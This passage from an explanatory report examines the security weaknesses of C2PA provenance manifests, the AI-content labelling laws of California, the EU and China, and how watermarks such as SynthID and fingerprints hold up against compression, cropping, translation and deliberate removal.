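**Stolen or misused keys.** Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another approved validator reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional because asking a certificate authority about a certificate can reveal which files someone is looking at. The analysts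 argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids it.

An outside service can certify when somebody signed a manifest. This timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The analysts did this with an image, and validators displayed the new date without warning.

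**Unprotected parts of the file.** The hard binding always skips the manifest, and it can skip other parts too. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location out of the hash so that users could delete it later without breaking the signature. The analysts replaced the location with a false one, and an approved validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. Signatures that cover only part of a file usually have this weakness. The analysts suggest signing the location separately, so that somebody could remove the location and its signature together but couldn't use that signature to validate a different location.

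An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later because its certificate had expired, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The certification programme wouldn't catch these problems because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* therefore advises against using C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

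The platform tests concern ordinary handling, which can strip a manifest and leave the viewer without information. The analysis concerns attackers, who can forge a date or place in the manifest and so give the viewer false information that a validator appears to confirm. Most of these attacks don't apply to a file that has only passed through honest systems, and its manifest remains decent evidence of where the file came from.

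The analysts report that version 2.3 of the specification, from early 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The coalition's security guidance had already conceded the point about removal. The research organisation RAND made a broader objection in a commentary titled *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, which Rubinlake cites as a warning against promising more security than these systems can deliver. C2PA describes its aim as recording provenance, though some of its supporters have advertised more than that. The security analysts agree with C2PA's description but complain that promotional material has overstated it.

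### California's rules for providers, platforms and cameras

Platforms may soon have less choice about whether to strip manifests. The California AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024 as SB 942, is the most direct attempt to change their behaviour. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and makers of cameras and phones. A second amendment, SB 1000, took effect when it was enacted on 30 September 2026.

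SB 942 required companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to place a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The disclosure had to name the provider and the system, give the time of creation, include a unique identifier and, as far as technically feasible, be very hard to remove. Providers also had to offer a free public tool for detecting it. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. It also rewrote the duties concerning detection tools, provenance data and companies that license the systems. Guides from before October 2026 are out of date on these points.

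The platforms' duties begin on 1 January 2027. AB 853 applies them to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Such a platform must:

- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body;
- show users that the data is available, if it reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content or that a device captured it;
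- let users inspect the data, for example on the page or by downloading the file with the data inside; and
- not knowingly strip such data or its digital signature, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible.

These requirements match the three questions about keeping, reading and showing. A platform that behaved in January 2027 as all eight did in the Post's test would probably be breaking the law. By then, more than a year will have passed since the first published tests, so a platform that blames its image library's default settings would seem to have a weak case that it doesn't strip manifests "knowingly". The condition about feasibility may matter more, because recompressing a picture breaks the hard binding even if the platform keeps every byte of the manifest. Cloudflare's service shows that re-signing is feasible for pictures, but the act doesn't explicitly require it.

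The duty protects only "system" provenance data, such as the type of device or the name of the AI system. It excludes data that could be linked to a particular user, so a platform may still remove the filmmaker's name. It also doesn't cover a CDN that resizes pictures for a newspaper's website, because the CDN isn't a social network, a file-sharing service or a search engine. The manifests that IPTC's crawler looks for would therefore gain little protection.

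From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in California will have to embed provenance data by default, although users may turn it off. Katz wrote in August 2026 that Apple, the most important holdout, had not committed to C2PA. The next month, Apple announced Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro feature that signs a photograph's pixel data at capture. Gregory, who has campaigned for such cameras for more than a decade, welcomes the feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) but notes that it leaves some questions unanswered. If phones sign by default, a photograph without a manifest will become more unusual, and stripping will be easier to notice.

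### The European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text so that others can detect the content as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

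Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply with the law. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, 82 companies have signed the code's section on marking and agreed to build a detector. Providers that haven't signed must still comply, and everyone offering generative AI in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to make its output detectable in some way.

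Article 50 has no equivalent of California's ban on stripping. It requires providers to mark their output robustly but doesn't require platforms to preserve the mark. Providers therefore have a reason to add watermarks, which are less likely than manifests to be destroyed by accident on a platform.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have been in force since 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. They require AI services to add visible or audible labels to many kinds of content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload and choose one of three notices:

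| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content to be AI-generated | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects signs of AI generation | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

The platform must then write its own name or code and a content number into the file's metadata. So a platform that has stripped the original label while recompressing a video is supposed to add a new one. The Measures also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels. The new label resembles C2PA's second manifest, except that the scheme relies more on the platform's duty to tell the truth than on a signature that viewers can verify. It suits a system where regulators supervise platforms closely, but is less useful to a viewer who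 doubts the platform.

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider must mark its output | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, since August 2026, with a final deadline of 2 December | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Platform must read the marks | From January 2027 | Not under Article 50 | Yes |
| Platform must keep or replace them | Must not knowingly strip them, from January 2027 | Not under Article 50 | Must write its own label |
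| Cameras and phones must sign | From January 2028 | No | No |

Neither the EU's law nor California's requires C2PA by name. Katz expects many companies to use it to comply with both, and to mark their output everywhere because running a separate version for each market would be inconvenient.

### Enforcement so far

EU regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Only California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can bring a case, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that private citizens can't sue.

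Early compliance was poor. After the rules took effect in August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Compliance Week reports that seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator. All 13 were large enough to fall under California's original threshold, so company size doesn't explain the missing tools.

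No public case appears to have been brought under California's act by early December 2026, and EU regulators have had only a few months to act. China's internet regulator, by contrast, has run campaigns against unlabelled AI content and penalised accounts that posted it.

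## Watermarks and fingerprints after re-encoding

A platform can drop a manifest without changing the picture because the manifest is stored beside the image data. An invisible watermark is a faint signal spread through the data itself, in the pixels of a picture, the samples of a sound recording or the word choices of a text, so it can survive a change of file format. It holds much less information than a manifest, often between 16 and a few hundred bits.

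The toy picture whose hash no longer matched after recompression had the brightness values 200, 202, 90 and 92. Suppose the image generator has a secret pattern of signs, + − − +, and adds 4 to each pixel marked plus and subtracts 4 from each pixel marked minus. A detector that knows the pattern multiplies each pixel value by its sign and adds the results.

| Picture | Pixels | Sum with the secret signs |
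|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 200, 202, 90, 92 | 0 |
| Marked | 204, 198, 86, 96 | 16 |
| Marked, then recompressed by rounding to the nearest 10 | 200, 200, 90, 100 | 10 |
| Marked, then halved in width and enlarged again | 201, 201, 91, 91 | 0 |

If a simple watermark raises one pixel's value and lowers its neighbor's, most of the signal survives recompression, but shrinking the image destroys it by averaging the two pixels together. Real watermarks spread the signal over many more pixels, and the best current ones are trained to use patterns that survive.

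### Training an encoder and a decoder

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the main example. By October 2026, more than 180 billion pieces of content from Google's products and those of partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia had SynthID marks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for pictures. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it, and Google trains them together:

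1. The encoder receives a picture and a payload, which is a string of bits that can identify, for example, the company using the system. It changes the pixels slightly.
2. The training software alters the result at random, for instance by cropping, rotating or compressing it.
3. The decoder examines the altered picture, without seeing the original, and estimates whether it has a mark and what the payload is. It also gets unmarked pictures.
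4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping marked pictures close to the originals.

A more visible mark would survive more changes and could hold more bits, so designers have to balance these benefits against visibility. For each method they compared, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings from people who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked versions of 1,000 generated pictures. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, added the fewest visible flaws. It stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

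The encoder works on finished pictures, so one mark can serve all of Google's image models. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but the decoder has to keep recognising old marks, because Google can't change pictures that people have already downloaded.

### Marking text through word choice

Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID-Text marks it while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time and often has several suitable words to choose from. The watermark uses a secret key to influence that choice, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains. A simplified version works like this:

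1. The key and the preceding words give each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software draws two words according to the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.
3. A detector with the key later recomputes the scores and counts the ones.

If the two drawn words differ, the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is three in four. If the model is certain of the next word, both draws give the same word, and the chance is one in two. If the model has a real choice half the time, about 125 words in a 200-word text score 1, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. Ordinary text would reach 125 by chance about once in 4,000 texts. In a 50-word text the same method gives about 31 ones, which ordinary text reaches 6% of the time, so short texts are hard to identify.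 So are texts that leave the model little choice, such as a list of dates.

The real system uses more rounds of comparison per word. Nature Asia's summary of the 2024 paper describes one mode that gives up some quality for a stronger mark and another that preserves quality. The second mode didn't appear to lower text quality in about 20 million live Gemini responses.

### How many bits must match

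A detector can recognise a marked picture by comparing the bits it reads with the payload it expects. Suppose the payload has 64 bits. If an unmarked picture gives random bits, each has an even chance of matching, so about 32 match on average. The detector therefore needs a threshold well above 32. The chance that an unmarked picture reaches a threshold of *k* is

P(*k*) = [C(64, *k*) + C(64, *k* + 1) + … + C(64, 64)] / 2⁶⁴

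where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 64 bits. The last column of the table assumes that re-encoding flips each bit of a marked picture with a probability of one in ten.

| Matching bits required | Chance that an unmarked picture passes | False alarms in a billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 33 | 30 million | Over 99.9% |
| 48 | 1 in 26,000 | 39,000 | Over 99.9% |
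| 51 | 1 in 1.06 million | 940 | 99.6% |
| 55 | 1 in 565 million | 2 | 89.7% |
| 60 | 1 in 27 trillion | Almost certainly none | 22% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about a thousand of them. The share of alarms that are wrong depends on how common marked pictures are. If the platform also received 100 million marked pictures, almost every alarm would be correct, but if it received only 1,000, about half would be wrong.

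False matches become more likely if the detector doesn't know which payload to expect. If it compares each picture with a database of a million 64-bit identifiers, at a threshold of 51 matching bits, an unmarked picture will match 0.94 of them on average. Longer payloads help. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) calculate in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a 256-bit mark needs only 167 matching bits for a false-match rate below one in a million, so it can lose 35% of its bits, compared with 20% for a 64-bit mark. A 16-bit payload can never reach that rate, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

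These calculations assume that the bits from unmarked pictures behave like independent coin flips. Gowal and colleagues point out that this is usually false, so they set SynthID's threshold by comparing a picture's score with the scores of known unmarked pictures. If *m* of the *n* unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, the estimated chance of a false alarm is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Estimating a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million this way takes at least 999,999 unmarked pictures.

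The rule for deciding whether a mark is present can matter more than the neural network that reads the bits. TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark, reports a mark whenever its error-correcting decoder can repair the bits into a valid code, which is sometimes possible even with random bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested four versions of TrustMark on 85 unmarked pictures and found false marks in 5.9% to 15.3% of them, counting a picture if the decoder reported a mark in the original or any of three altered copies. When they instead required 74 of the 100 bits to match an expected payload, none of the pictures passed. A sample of 85 is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 4.2%, so the much lower theoretical rate depends on the assumption that bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips.

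### Routine changes to pictures

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of routine change. They set each detector to allow an average of one false alarm in 1,000 pictures under the harshest settings, or a million in a billion. The table shows the share of marked pictures that three of the detectors found. Video Seal is an open-source watermark from Meta.

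| Change | SynthID-O | TrustMark-Q | Video Seal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 41% | 68% |
| Several changes together | 99.96% | 64–66% | 85% |
| Several changes together, harshest settings | 98.06% | 21–22% | 31% |

All three marks survive ordinary recompression but differ in how well they survive cropping and combined changes. SynthID-O did best overall in a comparison run by its own developers. *Pixel Seal* (2025), from Meta, likewise reports that Meta's newest watermark clearly beat its rivals on cropping.

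Kazempourradi and colleagues work for a company that makes provenance software, but it did not make any of the methods they compared. They tested only openly available models, which excludes SynthID. They also tested fingerprints, which are short codes computed from how a picture looks or how a recording sounds. Unlike a watermark, which has to be added before publication, a fingerprint needs no change to the file, but somebody must have stored the original's fingerprint for comparison.

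The next table gives their results for routine changes. The watermark column shows the share of bits read correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing. The fingerprint column shows how often a method ranked the right original first. They tested the image watermarks on 85 pictures and the audio watermarks on 46 clips. For the fingerprints, they matched 2,000 product photographs against nearly 99,000, and 1,000 recordings against 6,350.

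| Change | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | TrustMark-Q 99.9%, Pixel Seal 98.8% | Almost always found |
| Resizing to half | Survived in all the recommended methods | Almost always found |
| Crop to 70% of each side | TrustMark 60% | PDQ 0%, DINOv2-S 91% |
| Crop to 50% of each side | TrustMark 51%, Pixel Seal 83%, WAM 96% | Large crops defeat the simple hashes |
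| Picture inside a larger screenshot | TrustMark's identifier lost | Best method 18% |
| MP3 compression at 128 kb/s | AudioSeal 99.7% | Almost always found |
| Music or speech raised by two semitones | AudioSeal's identifier lost | Chromaprint 1%, CLAP 91% |

PDQ and Chromaprint are conventional fingerprints, while DINOv2-S and CLAP are neural networks that describe the content more generally. WAM is a watermark that can mark separate regions of a picture.

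The screenshot result is compatible with OpenAI's help page, which describes watermarks as more durable than metadata through changes like screenshots. A screenshot of only the picture mostly resizes and recompresses it, and good watermarks survive that. In the test, the picture filled only part of a larger image, so the detector had to find a smaller copy in an unfamiliar position.

Watermarks are harder to preserve in video because video compression stores much of each frame as its difference from neighbouring frames and can discard faint patterns. At their default strength, Pixel Seal and Video Seal each lost more than 5% of their bits on one of six short clips after common H.264 compression. Doubling the strength fixed this but made the marks more visible. Six clips are too few to rank the two methods.

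The computer that runs the detector can also affect the result. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same files on two types of processor, and in two of 13 files the results differed by up to two bits out of 256 because the processors converted colours slightly differently. A threshold well below a perfect match tolerates such errors, but a system that needs every bit to be right would give different answers on different computers.

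### Text after translation or summarising

A text watermark is in the words, so it survives when someone copies an AI-written article from a web page into an email, even though the formatting, metadata and any signature are lost.

Translation replaces the words that carry a text watermark. Summarising an article with a news aggregator's own model does the same, because that model chooses its own words. Any signal that remains comes from phrases copied from the article, and a 50-word summary would be too short to identify reliably even if every word were marked. If the aggregator's model adds its own watermark, a detector will find that one and nothing about the original author. Aggregators summarise articles as part of their normal service, so the changes that most damage a text watermark can be routine.

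### Deliberate removal

No one tried to remove a mark in the tests above. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can remove pixel watermarks by having another model rebuild the picture, with little visible damage. Their own attacks on fingerprints defeated every learned image method when the attacker had full access to it, using changes people wouldn't notice.

Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security as impossible and try to make attacks difficult. Google keeps its models private and can limit how often anyone queries the detector. These measures work better against casual removal than against a determined attacker. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence of a picture's origin, and a good score for surviving compression is no evidence that a watermark would survive an attack.

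### Finding a manifest after a platform has stripped it

OpenAI puts both Content Credentials and SynthID marks in its pictures because a manifest can hold more information and a watermark is more durable. C2PA's soft binding connects the two, so that a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to the full manifest. With a watermark it works as follows:

1. The image generator signs a manifest, stores a copy in an online database and puts an identifier for it in the watermark.
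2. A platform recompresses the picture and deletes the manifest from the file.
3. The viewer's software reads the identifier and asks the database for the manifest.
4. The software checks the manifest's signature. The hard binding no longer matches, so the viewer has to judge whether this is the same picture, for example from a preview in the manifest.

With a fingerprint, the software computes the code from the picture and the database looks for the closest stored one.

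C2PA specifies how to query such a database, but the signer or a company it hires has to run one. If the operator shuts it down, even a perfectly preserved watermark can no longer be looked up. C2PA's list of approved methods contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints in September 2026.

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how much the two approaches help each other. They marked the same files, applied 35 changes to the images, 20 to the audio and 24 to the video, and counted how often each method succeeded.

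| Medium | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2-S) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

Many of these changes were harsher than a platform's usual recompression. The video watermark also had an easier test, which checked only for a match with an expected identifier. Finding an unknown identifier in a large database is harder.

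Watermarks and fingerprints can also interfere with each other. Adding the TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint of 62% of pictures so much that it no longer matched the unmarked original. ISCC is the only open international standard among the fingerprints on C2PA's list. The signer can avoid the mismatch by computing the fingerprint from the marked version that it publishes.

### Wrong matches and copied marks

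A false match attaches the wrong history to a picture. For fingerprints, the risk grows with the size of the database. If each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of a false match, a search of 100,000 pictures produces one false match per 100 searches on average, and a search of 10 million pictures produces one per search. Keeping false matches to one in 100 searches of 10 million pictures would require a rate of one in a billion per comparison, which Kazempourradi and colleagues couldn't test with their data.

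Similar pictures are an even bigger problem. Online shops reuse one photograph for several products, such as the same design on different phone cases. Counting these near-copies as separate items required a higher threshold, which cut DINOv2-S's detection rate from 61% to 19%. A second check that compared details of the two pictures didn't help, because the details were the same.

A forger could also add an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look generated, or copy a news agency's watermark to a fake, which could lead viewers to the agency's manifest. SynthID's watermark depends on the picture, which makes it harder to transfer. Its designers also suggest checking that a picture has the right payload and matches a stored fingerprint, so that a forger would have to defeat both checks. Fingerprints need the watermark check too, since in the forgery tests the methods that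 best recognised altered copies were also the easiest to fool.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes how a manifest and a watermark can conflict even when neither system has been broken. A manifest with a valid signature can label a picture as human-made while the pixels contain a watermark from an AI generator. A viewer who checks only one of them will miss the conflict. Software should run both checks and show any conflict, but it can't determine which is right, because the signature only proves who signed the claim.

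### What the database and the mark reveal

Whoever runs a database of manifests can record which pictures people look up and when. If a watermark identifies one particular picture, they can also connect copies of it across the web and perhaps trace it to the account that generated it. Deleting the metadata, as a filmmaker hiding her identity would normally do, doesn't remove the identifier.

Fingerprints can reveal part of the picture, and manifests, which are public, can contain them. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to turn fingerprints back into tiny pictures with recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. In the worst case, the right original could be picked out of 5,000 for 1.9% of pictures, about 95 times the rate of guessing. Scrambling the fingerprint with a secret key reduced this to chance for anyone without the key. However, only the key holder can then compute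 a matching fingerprint, so other people have to send the key holder their pictures.

### Reading another company's mark

A watermark detector learns to recognise the patterns of its own encoder, so it generally can't read another company's mark. Checking for all 44 watermarks on C2PA's list would require 44 detectors. If each had a false-alarm rate of one in a million, together they could wrongly flag up to 44,000 pictures in a billion.

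Companies have started to reduce this problem by sharing SynthID. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was adopting SynthID, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* describes this as the watermark's first use in a major rival's output. On 7 October, Google opened a public detector that covers its own tools and those of its partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will work with Apple's models "soon".

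Detectors that look for the same watermark can give different results. OpenAI's checker looks for SynthID marks, as Google's does, but it reports only content from OpenAI's own tools. It would return no result for a Gemini picture, even though the picture contains the same kind of mark. Google's detector covers more companies, so it is the better first check for a picture of unknown origin.

Anyone can verify a manifest on their own computer with the signer's public key, but watermarks can't yet be checked as independently. A published decoder would let attackers test their changes until the mark disappeared, and *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) examines why it is hard to build a mark that anyone can check and that also survives changes. People who use SynthID's detector therefore have to upload the picture and trust Google's answer, much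 as a shop trusts its CDN to check a signed request. None of these detectors can identify pictures from generators that add no watermark.
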